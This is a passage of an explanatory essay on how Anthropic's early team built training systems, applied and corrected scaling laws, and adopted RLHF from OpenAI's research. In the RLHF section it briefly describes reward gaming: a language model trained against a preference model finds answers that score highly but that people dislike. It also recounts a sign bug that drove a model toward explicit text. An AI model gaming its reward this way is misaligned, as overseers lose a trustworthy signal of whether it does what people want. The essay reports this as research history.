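Imbue, an AI company that trained a 70-billion-parameter model, described this part of the work as the difference between success and failure. Basic training tools have little built-in fault tolerance, so when something breaks, the job stops and someone has to find the cause before restarting it. Imbue had trouble even getting the chips to exchange a simple test message.

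Few teams publish details of how training runs at GPT-3's scale go wrong. In 2024, Latent Space remarked that hardly any had come out since Meta released OPT-175B, its copy of GPT-3, in 2022. In early 2021 even OPT-175B did not exist, so a newcomer had very little to read on the subject.

### Anthropic's training system

In a 2025 interview with Y Combinator, transcribed in InfoCaptor's *Anthropic Co-founder*, Tom Brown said his two main projects in Anthropic's first year were building the software for training a model and getting the computing power to run it. He recalled that about 25 people from OpenAI had joined within a few months, and said it helped that they already knew how to work together.

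Brown's figure is well above the fourteen or so people that Tech Brew's report implied for June 2021. He may have been including later arrivals, or the press may have missed some people. He was also a founder recalling a success four years later, so his number is only a rough guide. But if it is even nearly right, Anthropic started with most of a working team, not just a few experts.

Joseph was one of the main builders of the new training system. In *Why and how of scaling large language models*, a talk for users of the machine-learning toolkit PyTorch, Joseph (2022) explained how to use many machines efficiently in a single training run. According to bigdegenenergy's summary of the 2025 interview, the team at Anthropic wrote their own framework for distributed training instead of relying on ready-made ones.

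By early 2020, Nvidia and Microsoft had both released free frameworks for splitting up large models. Writing one from scratch takes months, but the people who write it can change any part of it and know where to look when it fails.

The team also wrote their own profilers, tools that record how long each operation takes. An ordinary profiler covers one machine. On a large cluster, a chip may be idle because it is waiting for another machine, and an engineer can see this only by lining up the records from many machines.

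One of the stranger jobs was working out how a cloud provider had laid out its data centre. Messages between distant machines take longer, and a company that rents a thousand chips may not know which ones are close together. Engineers can find out by timing messages between pairs of machines and grouping those with the shortest times. They can then assign the parts of the training job that communicate most to chips that are near each other.

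According to the summary, this work let a small start-up compete with much larger companies. Joseph runs the team that did it, so he has a reason to favour that view, but the benefit could have been large, judging by the arithmetic of utilisation.

Brown said a more general lesson from GPT-3 was that reliable software let the team try out ideas quickly. OpenAI had moved from Google's TPU chips and TensorFlow software to GPUs and PyTorch, partly because PyTorch was better software. By 2025, however, Anthropic was using GPUs, TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips, which gave it access to more computing power but meant dividing its performance engineers among three platforms.

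The founders' experience also had gaps. Anthropic had an early version of Claude running in Slack in the summer of 2022. In the interview that InfoCaptor transcribed, Brown said the company could not have launched it as a product then because it had not built the systems to serve many users.

### The 52-billion-parameter model

Anthropic published its first large language models in December 2021, in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*. The team trained seven models, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, each roughly four times the size of the one before. It trained them mainly to experiment with making an assistant helpful, honest and harmless.

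| | GPT-3 | Anthropic's largest model in 2021 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Parameters | 175 billion | 52 billion |
| Layers | 96 | 64 |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 400 billion |
| Longest text it can process at once | 2,048 tokens | 8,192 tokens |
| Training compute (6 × N × D) | 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP | 1.25 × 10^23 FLOP |

The 52-billion-parameter model therefore took about 40% of GPT-3's compute. The formula slightly understates Anthropic's total because it leaves out the computation that relates each token to earlier ones in the same text. This computation grows with the length of the text. It adds about 8% for Anthropic's model and at most 1.4% for GPT-3, raising the ratio to about 42%. The six smaller models together used about a third as much compute as the largest one.

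Anthropic's training data resembled GPT-3's, with some changes. Filtered web pages made up 55% of the tokens and books from the internet made up 32%. Most of the smaller sources came from the Pile, a public collection of training text. A tenth of the data was Python code. The team removed near-duplicates across the whole collection and never trained the model on the same data twice. Ben Mann, who had filtered the data for GPT-3, led the data collection.

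The paper describes the training as "substantially similar" to that of GPT-3 and its predecessors. So within about a year of leaving OpenAI, the group had written a new training system, obtained enough chips and repeated a familiar process at less than half of GPT-3's scale. This is good evidence that they could rebuild quickly, but weaker evidence that they knew how to go further than OpenAI had.

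Better hardware may have helped too. In 2020 Nvidia released the A100, with a peak speed two and a half times that of the V100. Training the 52-billion-parameter model would take 58 days on a thousand V100s at 20% utilisation, and 12 days on a thousand A100s at 40%. The newer chips account for slightly more of that difference than the higher utilisation. Anthropic's account of pretraining, like OpenAI's, leaves out the number of chips, the utilisation and the faults.

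### Veterans and newcomers

Preparing the data probably did not require having worked on GPT-3. The recipe and the raw web pages were public, and so was the Pile by the start of 2021. Mann's experience would have prevented some mistakes, but a careful newcomer could have checked the filters on a small sample before paying for a long run.

A strong systems engineer could also have learned to split the model across GPUs, since the arithmetic is simple and free software already handled much of the task. Experience helps in choosing an arrangement, but a team can test several for a few minutes each and keep the fastest. Engineers can also improve utilisation by trial and error, because they quickly see the effect of each change. The veterans had less of an advantage here than one might expect, since GPT-3's utilisation was apparently low and the staff who had tuned the clusters and written the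 fastest code had stayed at OpenAI.

The staff list for Anthropic's first models supports this. The paper names Joseph, Tom Henighan and Andy Jones as core contributors to the training and sampling infrastructure. Jones had been an independent researcher, and Nelson Elhage, who also worked on the infrastructure, had been an engineer at the payments company Stripe. Joseph had worked at OpenAI, but on models that write code, and he was not an author of the GPT-3 paper. But Brown and McCandlish led the group, so the newcomers could ask them for guidance.

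Brown's career also suggests that engineers could learn this work. He came from start-ups, taught himself machine learning over about six months in 2015, and by his own account did no machine learning in his first nine months at OpenAI. A few years later he was one of the lead engineers on GPT-3. When he first asked about a job, Greg Brockman told him that very few people knew both machine learning and distributed systems. It took Brown several years at OpenAI and Google to learn both.

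Veterans were probably most valuable when a long run went wrong. A team can't practise for this cheaply, because some problems appear only at full size or after weeks of training. According to Summify's *Anthropic Head of Pretraining on Scaling Laws*, another automated summary of the 2025 interview, Joseph warned that a subtle bug can derail months of work and said that very few people understand the whole system, from how a model should learn to how bytes should move between machines. At Anthropic, Henighan researched one of these problems, the numerical stability of large training runs, while managing the cluster.

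A newcomer could still have learned to train models at this scale from a few failed runs, much as the Canadian laser builders learned from their failures. But for a company with a thousand chips and no product, each failed run could have used up months of its first year and a good part of its money.

The veterans also had better reason to believe a long training run was worth starting. Joseph told 80,000 Hours in 2024 that steady improvement from small models up to GPT-2 had given OpenAI the confidence to pay for GPT-3.

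## Scaling laws as a way to plan training runs

Language models improved so steadily with scale that OpenAI was confident enough to pay for GPT-3 and could describe the improvement with formulas. It published these in January 2020, four months before GPT-3. A laboratory could use them to forecast a bigger model's loss and to decide how to divide its money between a bigger model and more text. Anthropic's founders included the people who had led this research, but the results were already public when they started the company.

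### How a scaling law is made

Kaplan and colleagues trained models ranging from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens of text from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. They held back some of the text to measure each model's loss, then plotted the results on logarithmic axes, where equal distances stand for equal multiples. The points lay close to a straight line, which on such a plot means a power law, in which every tenfold increase in size cuts the loss by the same percentage. A planner can extend the line to predict the loss of a model that nobody has trained yet.

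The team fitted a separate line for each thing that can hold a model back:

L(N) = (8.8 × 10^13 / N)^0.076

L(D) = (5.4 × 10^13 / D)^0.095

L(C) = (3.1 × 10^8 / C)^0.050

The formula for parameters, N, applies when there is plenty of text. The formula for data, D, applies when the model is large and training stops before the model starts to memorise. The formula for compute, C, applies when the team divides its compute in the best way. C is measured in petaflop-days. One petaflop-day is a day's work at 10^15 operations per second, or 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP. N excludes the embedding parameters, which are mainly a table of numbers representing each token in the vocabulary.

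Ten times the compute cuts the loss by about 11% (a factor of 10^−0.050, or 0.89). Ten times the parameters cuts it by 16%, and ten times the data by 20%, as long as nothing else limits performance. The compute formula gives a loss of 2.66 at one petaflop-day and 1.88 at a thousand, which means the model's typical probability for the correct next token rises from about 7% to 15%. Halving the loss would take about a million times the compute.

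Suppose a company has enough compute for one training run of a thousand petaflop-days. It can first use 1% of that compute to train ten models on one petaflop-day each, and use their results to predict the loss of the big one. The prediction can also help reveal bugs during the big run. A model with a bug in its training code usually still learns something, so its loss curve may look normal until someone compares it with the predicted one.

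Small runs can also help a team choose between designs, but only if the team accounts for random variation between runs. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that the loss varies by about 0.02 from one random starting point to another. At a loss of 2.66, that is equivalent to a 16% difference in compute under their compute formula. A team that trains each design once could easily miss an improvement equivalent to 10% more compute, or see one that isn't there.

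The team found that the shape of a model mattered little. A network with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers and a similar number of parameters. This saved planners a lot of searching for the best shape, although closing even a 3% gap would take about 80% more compute, according to the compute formula.

Kaplan and colleagues admitted that they had no solid theory for any of these laws and therefore couldn't say when to trust them. That is still largely true. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical account of deep learning, writes the general law as

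L(C) = L∞ + A × C^−α

where L∞ is a floor that no amount of compute can get below, because text is never perfectly predictable. It treats the law as a local empirical model, since experiments in different ranges can give different slopes.

### Choosing the batch size

The GPT-3 team chose its batch size using a method from McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei's *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (2018). At the time, most researchers found a good size by trial and error.

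The gradient from one batch is an estimate of the gradient over all the text, much as an opinion poll is an estimate of what a whole country thinks. With a tiny batch the estimate is mostly noise. With an enormous one it is almost exact, and doubling the batch again wastes compute. The useful limit lies roughly where the noise and the signal are the same size, and McCandlish and colleagues called it the gradient noise scale. In its simplest form,

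B_noise = (sum of the variances of the gradient's components) / (squared length of the gradient)

where the variances are those between individual training examples. The progress from one step with a batch of size B is then

progress = maximum progress / (1 + B_noise / B)

A batch equal to the noise scale gets half the maximum progress per step, and a batch ten times larger gets 91%.

Over a whole run this becomes a trade-off between time and money. If S is the number of steps needed to reach a given loss, and E is the amount of data processed on the way, then

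(S / S_min − 1) × (E / E_min − 1) = 1

At the critical batch size, which is close to the noise scale, a run takes twice the minimum number of steps and twice the minimum amount of data. With a batch four times larger, it takes 1.25 times the minimum number of steps but five times the minimum amount of data. A company with spare chips and a deadline might accept that trade-off, but a start-up that rents its chips by the hour probably wouldn't.

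McCandlish and colleagues tested the idea on eight tasks, including image recognition and the computer game Dota 2. The noise scale predicted the largest useful batch to within about a factor of ten, even though that batch size ranged from tens of thousands of examples to millions. Measuring the noise scale takes almost no extra computation in a run that splits each batch among many chips, because each group of chips already computes its own gradient.

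The noise scale also grows as a model improves. Kaplan and colleagues found that, for language models, the critical batch size doubles for every 13% fall in loss and, at a given loss, hardly depends on the model's size. This fits the GPT-3 team's decision to start with small batches and increase their size early in training.

OpenAI kept some of this expertise when the three named researchers left for Anthropic. The Dota team had made the measurements on Dota, and one member of that team, Jakub Pachocki, is now OpenAI's chief scientist.

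### Scaling research after the departures

The founders kept working on scaling. Danny Hernandez, Jared Kaplan, Tom Henighan and Sam McCandlish published the first paper, *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, in February 2021, during the move. They had done the research at OpenAI, and all four were at Anthropic by the end of the year.

"Scaling Laws for Transfer" measured how much pretraining on ordinary text helps a model that then learns to write Python code. It compared pretrained models with models of the same size trained only on Python, and estimated how much extra Python the Python-only models would need to reach the same loss. When Python was scarce, this extra amount, called the "transferred" data, grew with the 0.38 power of model size and the 0.18 power of the amount of Python. Making the model ten times larger therefore multiplied the transferred data by 2.4, about as much as collecting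 a hundred times more Python would. For a company without much specialised data, this was a good reason to pretrain a large general model first.

At Anthropic, Deep Ganguli, Hernandez, Liane Lovitt and colleagues set out the limits of such forecasts in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022). A model's overall loss is predictable, but its ability at a particular task may not be. In their example of GPT-3 adding three-digit numbers, models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1% of the sums right, the 13-billion-parameter model got 8%, and the full GPT-3 got 80%. Nobody looking only at the smaller models would have expected the last figure. They also argued that predictable loss makes large models a less risky investment, which gives companies a reason to build them before knowing what they can do.

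In *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* (2022), Hernandez, Tom Brown, Tom Conerly and colleagues studied how repeated text in the training data affects a model's performance. Filters for duplicate text always miss some, so the team tested its effect by repeating a small part of the data many times and keeping the rest unique. In one experiment they repeated 0.1% of the data 100 times, making up 10% of the tokens the model saw. An 800-million-parameter model then performed only as well as a model half its size. The damage was worst at intermediate amounts of repetition, probably because the model could memorise the repeated text but used much of its capacity to do so.

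The result suggests that a scaling forecast can go wrong even when a team reads the formula correctly. A few documents that the filter lets through hundreds of times can harm a model as much as a large cut in compute. Papers on pretraining rarely describe such faults, but a team that has measured one knows to look for it.

### The Chinchilla correction

The scaling law that Anthropic's founders brought with them contained a serious mistake. Kaplan and colleagues had concluded that the best model size grows with the 0.73 power of compute, and the amount of data with only the 0.27 power. They advised training very large models on relatively little text and stopping while the loss was still about 10% above the value it would eventually reach.

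In March 2022, Jordan Hoffmann, Sebastian Borgeaud, Arthur Mensch and colleagues at Google's DeepMind published *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained over 400 models, with 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. Their three methods gave exponents of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46 for how optimal model size grows with compute, so parameters and data should grow at about the same rate.

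If the compute budget for a model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens grows tenfold, the 2020 law says the model should grow by a factor of 10^0.73, or 5.4, and the data by 1.9, giving 5.4 billion parameters and 37 billion tokens. Under DeepMind's even split, both grow by a factor of 3.2, giving 3.2 billion parameters and 63 billion tokens. The gap widens with scale, and for a budget a thousand times larger, the 2020 law gives a model about five times as big as the even split does, with about a fifth of the data.

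To test their result, the DeepMind team trained a model called Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters to Gopher's 280 billion, but it trained on 1.4 trillion tokens instead of 300 billion. It scored 67.5% on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, over seven percentage points better than Gopher. Because it was smaller, it also took much less compute to run.

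The DeepMind team's formula for the loss has separate terms for size and data:

L = 1.69 + 406 / N^0.34 + 411 / D^0.28

For GPT-3, the size term comes to 0.06 and the data term to 0.25, so the model's main weakness was too little training text. A 2024 replication by Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues found errors in this fit. Their corrected version puts the data term at about 0.13, which is still twice the size term.

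The table compares three models with what each rule would have recommended for the same training compute. The recommendations from the 2020 law assume training at the critical batch size. They are also rough, because they extend the formula to models over a hundred times larger than any in the original experiments.

| | GPT-3 | Anthropic's largest model in 2021 | Chinchilla |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
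| Parameters | 175 billion | 52 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 400 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Tokens per parameter | 1.7 | 7.7 | 20 |
| Best size under the 2020 law | about 310 billion | about 160 billion | about 490 billion |
| Best size at 20 tokens per parameter | about 51 billion | about 32 billion | 70 billion |

Anthropic's model was a third of the size that its founders' own scaling law implied, and closer to the answer DeepMind published three months later. Anthropic may not have discovered the mistake, since a smaller model is also cheaper to run and easier to fit on a limited number of chips, and the company wanted it mainly for experiments. But the choice suggests that the people who derived the law didn't follow it strictly, and that the mistake hurt Anthropic less than it hurt some of the teams that had only read the paper.

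### What caused the mistake

The DeepMind team blamed the learning rate schedule. Much of the final improvement in a training run comes as the learning rate falls towards the end. Kaplan and colleagues had used a schedule of the same length for all their models, so a measurement taken partway through made a short run look worse than it would have with a schedule matched to its length. However, two papers from June 2024 found other causes.

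*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, by Tim Pearce and Jinyeop Song, traced most of the discrepancy to the missing embedding parameters. One small model in the 2020 experiments, with 2 layers and a width of 128, had a published size of about 0.4 million parameters, but about 7 million with embeddings included. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the embeddings added only about 5%.

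A simplified version of their argument shows how this bends the exponent. In a very small model nearly all the parameters are embeddings, whose number grows in proportion to the network's width, *w*. The other parameters grow roughly with *w*³, if the network gets deeper as it gets wider. Suppose that DeepMind was right, and the best amount of data grows in step with the total number of parameters, and so with *w*. Someone who counts only the other parameters will then find that

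counted parameters ∝ w³

counted compute ∝ w³ × w = w⁴

counted parameters ∝ (counted compute)^(3/4)

That exponent of 0.75 is close to the 0.73 that Kaplan and colleagues reported, although the true split is equal. The distortion fades as models grow, because embeddings become a smaller share of the parameters, so a study of larger models would have been less likely to make the mistake.

In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Tomer Porian, Mitchell Wortsman and colleagues reproduced the 2020 result, then changed one thing at a time until it agreed with DeepMind's. The three changes were to count the compute used by the network's last layer, shorten the warm-up (the period at the start of training when the learning rate rises), and tune the optimiser's settings separately for different model sizes. They also found that the learning-rate schedule DeepMind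 had blamed for the discrepancy was not essential.

Kaplan and colleagues normally warmed up the learning rate over 3,000 steps of about 524,000 tokens each, or 1.6 billion tokens in total. Their formula implies that the best run on a thousandth of a petaflop-day would use only about 3 billion tokens, so the learning rate would have been rising for about half of it. This made short runs look inefficient, which at small budgets favoured smaller models trained for longer. As a result, the best model size appeared to grow faster with budget than it really did.

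In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues noticed that their formulas for compute and data contradicted each other at large scales. If data grew as slowly as they recommended, the model would eventually have too little text to reach the loss that the compute formula predicted. They estimated that the two predictions would cross at about 10,000 petaflop-days of compute, give or take a factor of ten. GPT-3, at about 3,600, was already within that range. They suggested that the crossing might mark the point where a model had learned all the reliable information in text. After Chinchilla, it looks more like a result of growing the data too slowly.

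Later work by the same group did not catch the problem, possibly because it repeated the same methods. Henighan, Kaplan, Mor Katz and colleagues published *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* from OpenAI in October 2020. They found power laws for images, video and mathematics as well as text, and in all of them the best model size grew as roughly the 0.7 power of compute.

### What readers of the formulas still lacked

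The causes of the mistake complicate the idea that Anthropic's advantage lay in unpublished experimental skill. Kaplan and colleagues reported the length of the warm-up and said that they had left out the embeddings, but neither they nor their readers knew that these details mattered. The laser builders similarly kept a wire short without knowing why, but their choice happened to work.

The correction also came from outsiders, as none of the ten people who wrote the 2020 paper worked on Chinchilla. DeepMind had plenty of compute and good experimenters, and within about two years it knew more about how to split a training budget than OpenAI had published. So a strong laboratory could learn this part of the know-how without hiring anyone who already had it.

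Experience still helped in less visible ways. Someone who has fitted many of these curves knows which small runs to distrust and how many times to repeat a comparison. They also have a sense of whether a bend in the curve comes from a bug or means the scaling law no longer holds. But there are no public records of how often these skills helped Anthropic avoid a bad decision, so their value is hard to measure.

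The founders have put more weight on their belief in scaling, which they say few others shared. If so, it would have been an advantage, because a competitor who expected the gains from scaling to level off would have had no reason to pay for a larger model.

*Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, a 2017 paper by Joel Hestness and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu, had already reported that errors fall as power laws in several areas of machine learning. Kaplan and colleagues cited this work and noted one disagreement, the Baidu team's finding that data should grow faster than model size. Baidu's finding was closer to the later answer than OpenAI's was. Kaplan and colleagues also mentioned another group's work, which made similar predictions and appeared just after they had finished their own.

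The computer scientist Rich Sutton also argued for scale in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, claiming that general methods that use more computation are the most effective in the long run. Google released a language model with 11 billion parameters in October 2019, and Microsoft announced one with 17 billion in February 2020.

But believing in the trend did not always lead companies to invest in it. GPT-3 was ten times larger than Microsoft's model. Google and several other companies could easily have afforded the roughly $5 million it probably cost, but none of them trained a model that large first. Ben Cottier, who studied how the technology behind GPT-3 spread, has also gathered evidence of doubts about scaling at other laboratories. According to Karen Hao, many colleagues within OpenAI also doubted the plan for GPT-3. This evidence supports the founders' claim fairly well for the period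 before May 2020.

The argument that belief in scaling set Anthropic's founders apart is much weaker for the company's own first years. GPT-3 was itself the best evidence for scaling, and the believers who stayed at OpenAI kept using scaling laws. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. By then Anthropic's founders were not the only people with the belief or the skill to act on it. In early 2021 the belief probably helped them move faster, because they could start building a training system for large models without first having to convince one another that it was worthwhile.

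### Loss curves in 2026

Laboratories stopped publishing much about their scaling research as competition increased, so OpenAI's release of almost four years of results in November 2026 was a surprise. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) proposed that developers use loss (called log-perplexity in the post) as a common measure of progress when setting safety limits, and gave OpenAI's own figures as a first step.

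Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the data for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The data cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same held-out sample of OpenAI's code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. At the new rate, loss falls about as much in six months as it did in the previous three years.

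Steady growth in compute can't produce a curve like that. Under a power law with a floor, if compute grows by the same factor every year, each year's fall in loss is slightly smaller than the last. Even without the floor, for the slope to become seven times as steep, compute that had been doubling every year would have to start growing 128-fold a year. Either OpenAI had been holding back far more compute than it used for pretraining, or it had become much better at turning compute into lower loss, or both.

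gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues for a fairly mundane explanation. OpenAI had reportedly failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Once it fixed the problem, it could apply two years of accumulated research and a stock of unused computing power almost at once. On this view the sharp bend is partly the result of an unusually flat stretch before it. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes how flat it was, with little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart.

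If gw is right, the episode is also evidence that training a larger model takes know-how that scaling formulas don't supply. The formulas can predict the loss a bigger run should reach, but OpenAI still struggled to train a larger model successfully in 2024, despite having more money and computing power than almost anyone, a published literature on scaling and years of experience.

The data may also be unreliable. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens, which changes the loss per token unless corrected for. The test sample was also small. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve might be a measurement artefact, although Don't Worry About the Vase calls this unlikely. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, points out that OpenAI plotted loss against date, not training compute. The chart therefore can't show whether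 the models follow the old scaling law, a new one or none at all.

In December, Anthropic published its own loss curve, which also falls over time, in a post by Jared Kaplan, now the company's chief science officer. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) still recommends loss as a research tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but sees drawbacks in basing a safety limit on it. One drawback is that loss doesn't capture the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining.

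Better training text may explain part of the recent progress. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined public model designs and public datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained small models on the combinations, and compared their scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks. They found that better data had made training 12 times as efficient, while better model designs had made it 3.7 times as efficient. Their largest runs used about 30,000 times less compute than GPT-3, so the ratio may differ at full scale. If the finding holds for large models, much of the know-how that matters in pretraining is now about choosing and preparing text, and laboratories publish far less about their data than about their model designs.

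## Training from human feedback, from OpenAI to Claude

A pretrained model only continues text. Someone who types in a question may get more questions back, because lists of questions are common on the web. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) did more than any other method to turn such models into assistants like ChatGPT and Claude. Dario Amodei and Tom Brown had worked on it since 2017, but most of the people who adapted it to language models at OpenAI did not go with them to Anthropic.

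### How RLHF works

RLHF starts with comparisons. A person reads a prompt and two answers from a model, and picks the better answer.

The developers then train a preference model to predict these choices. It is usually a copy of the language model with a new final layer, which gives each answer a single number as its score. If answer A scores r_A and answer B scores r_B, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

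P = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Equal scores give 50%. A gap of 1 gives 1 / (1 + 0.37), or 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Only the gap matters, so adding ten points to every score would not change the percentages. Chess players' Elo ratings work the same way, and a gap of 1 equals about 174 Elo points.

Training adjusts the preference model's parameters to reduce

loss = ln(1 + e^(r_bad − r_good))

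where r_good is the score of the answer the person chose. This equals −ln P, so it is the loss from pretraining applied to a person's choice instead of the next token. If the chosen answer scores 1 point higher than the other, the loss is 0.31. If it scores 1 point lower, the loss is 1.31.

Reinforcement learning comes next. The language model writes an answer, the preference model scores it, and an algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimisation) adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Nobody has to read these answers, so the language model can train on millions of them using tens of thousands of human comparisons.

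The danger is that the preference model is reliable only for answers similar to those it has seen. With enough training, the language model will find strange answers that score well and that no person would like. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

reward = r(y) − β × ln(π(y) / π₀(y))

Here π(y) is the probability the language model now gives to answer y, π₀(y) is the probability it gave at the start, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The average of the logarithm over the model's own answers is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

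In theory, the best model under this reward gives each answer a probability proportional to π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β). Suppose two answers start out equally likely and one scores a point higher. The higher-scoring answer ends up about 2.7 times as likely as the other with β = 1, and about 22,000 times as likely with β = 0.1. A weak penalty therefore lets small differences in score override almost everything the model learned in pretraining, unless the developers stop training early.

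### The work at OpenAI

The first experiments in this line of research used video games and simulated robots. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues wanted to teach a program tasks that people can recognise but can't easily demonstrate. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second clips and typically took three to five seconds to choose the better one. About an hour of this feedback was enough to teach behaviours such as a backflip, which are hard to score with a handwritten formula. People judged less than 1% of what the program did, and a reward model trained on their choices scored the rest.

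OpenAI never had this know-how to itself. Other researchers had already tried the same basic approach on simpler problems, and three of the paper's six authors worked at DeepMind.

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues applied the method to a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. They used 5,000 comparisons to train it to continue stories in a cheerful or a vivid style. Labelers (the people paid to compare outputs) preferred the results to the original model's at least 86% of the time.

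Summaries went less well. After training on 60,000 comparisons, the model mostly copied, taking 98% of the sentences in its news summaries whole from the articles. Labelers still preferred these summaries to human-written ones, perhaps because copied sentences are quick to check for accuracy. The researchers had wanted something better. When picking the best of four outputs, they agreed with the labelers only about 40% of the time and with one another about 60% of the time.

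The team was open about what had gone wrong. Early on, they had asked labelers for scores from 1 to 10, but the labelers' standards drifted as the model changed. They had also collected comparisons continuously during training, so a bug in any part of the system stopped everything, and bad labels were already in use by the time anyone noticed them. They recommended collecting comparisons in batches instead.

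In one run, a coding mistake reversed the signs of both the reward and the penalty. The model kept writing fluent text, but training now pushed it toward whatever labelers would rate worst. Labelers had instructions to mark down sexually explicit text, so the model soon wrote nothing else. The researchers were asleep and found out only when the run had finished.

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, switched to collecting feedback in batches and worked much more closely with their labelers, answering questions in a shared chat room and giving regular feedback. Labelers then agreed with researchers 77% of the time, about as often as researchers agreed with one another. The team collected 64,832 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. People preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on these comparisons to human-written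 ones 61% of the time. The figure was 43% for a model ten times larger that was trained only to imitate the human-written summaries.

They also measured what happens when training optimizes too strongly for the reward model's scores. As they weakened the penalty, people's ratings of the summaries first rose and then fell. Eventually the reward model's scores became negatively correlated with people's preferences.

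### The people who knew the method

Of the fourteen people who wrote these three papers, only Amodei (all three) and Brown (the first two) also co-wrote Anthropic's 2021 and 2022 papers on assistants.

Paul Christiano, who had led the team working on summaries, left for the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit. Much of his team stayed at OpenAI and built InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) introduced it in March 2022, when Long Ouyang, Jeff Wu, Ryan Lowe and Alec Radford were all still at OpenAI. Jan Leike had moved to OpenAI from DeepMind and led the alignment team with Lowe, while Geoffrey Irving had left OpenAI for DeepMind. Daniel Ziegler, Nisan Stiennon and Chelsea Voss do not appear on Anthropic's assistant papers. Leike did join Anthropic, but only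 in May 2024, two months after Claude 3 Opus was released.

Judging by these lists, Anthropic gained much less of OpenAI's skill in RLHF than of its skill in pretraining. Three of the four people who had run GPT-3's pretraining experiments went to Anthropic, but only two of these fourteen did, and neither was a lead author of the papers on language. Amanda Askell narrows the gap a little, since she is an author of the InstructGPT paper for work she did before leaving OpenAI. Brown and Ben Mann had also helped train the models that the summary team started from.

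In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic wrote that "we do not have much experience applying RL techniques to large generative models." They reported some unstable training runs and only rudimentary searches for good settings. Yuntao Bai ran most of the RLHF experiments, while Andy Jones and Kamal Ndousse built the software for reinforcement learning and wrote the PPO code. None of the three had co-authored the earlier preference papers. Amodei led the effort to build and test the system, and Brown worked on its design and stability.

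Anthropic's newcomers could learn a lot from what OpenAI had published. The preference papers gave the formulas and described many of the mistakes, and OpenAI also released some code and data. Bai and colleagues followed the published procedure from the work on summaries, and thanked Christiano, Leike and Wu for comments on their draft. Comments on a draft are weaker contact than the laboratory visits that helped the laser builders Harry Collins studied, but the newcomers had at least some access to people who had made the method work.

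Mistakes in RLHF also waste less compute than mistakes in pretraining. Stiennon and colleagues needed about 320 GPU-days of reinforcement learning for a model with 6.7 billion parameters. If compute grows in proportion to model size, a 52-billion-parameter model would need roughly 2,500 GPU-days, or two and a half days on a thousand of the same chips. A team can redo a run that short several times if it fails. Good human comparisons are harder to get quickly, as the summary project took thousands of hours of labelers' time.

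Pretraining experience probably helped too. PPO usually needs several large networks at once, including the language model, a frozen copy of its starting point, the preference model, and a network that estimates the score an answer is likely to get. At 52 billion parameters each and 2 bytes per parameter, these four networks would need 416 gigabytes before any training began. Anthropic's founders were very familiar with problems like splitting such networks across chips. Nicholas Joseph helped build a single framework that could train both language models and preference models.

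### Anthropic's first assistant

Anthropic began with simpler methods than RLHF. For *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, its first paper on assistants, Catherine Olsson and Jared Kaplan wrote a prompt of 14 invented conversations in which an assistant was always polite, helpful and accurate. The team put this prompt before the user's input so that the model would continue in the same manner. None of the conversations included a refusal of a harmful request, but the models often avoided harmful behaviour anyway. The prompt made smaller models worse at writing code and the two largest slightly better.

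The prompt ran to 4,600 words. That is probably about 6,000 tokens, out of a maximum of 8,192 for the prompt and the conversation together. To free up this space, the team developed context distillation, which trains a model to behave as though it had read the prompt. If C is the prompt and X is other text, the training loss is

loss = KL(p₀(X given C), p(X))

where p₀ is the original model and p is the one in training. The new model learns to give the predictions that the old one would have given with the prompt in front of it.

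Ordinary fine-tuning on the prompt would have a different effect. A model given the numbers 1 to 63 predicts 64 next, but fine-tuning it on that list would make it more likely to produce lists starting at 1, without making it predict 64 straight away. Context distillation kept most of the benefit of the prompt, although people still preferred the prompted model in about 53% of comparisons.

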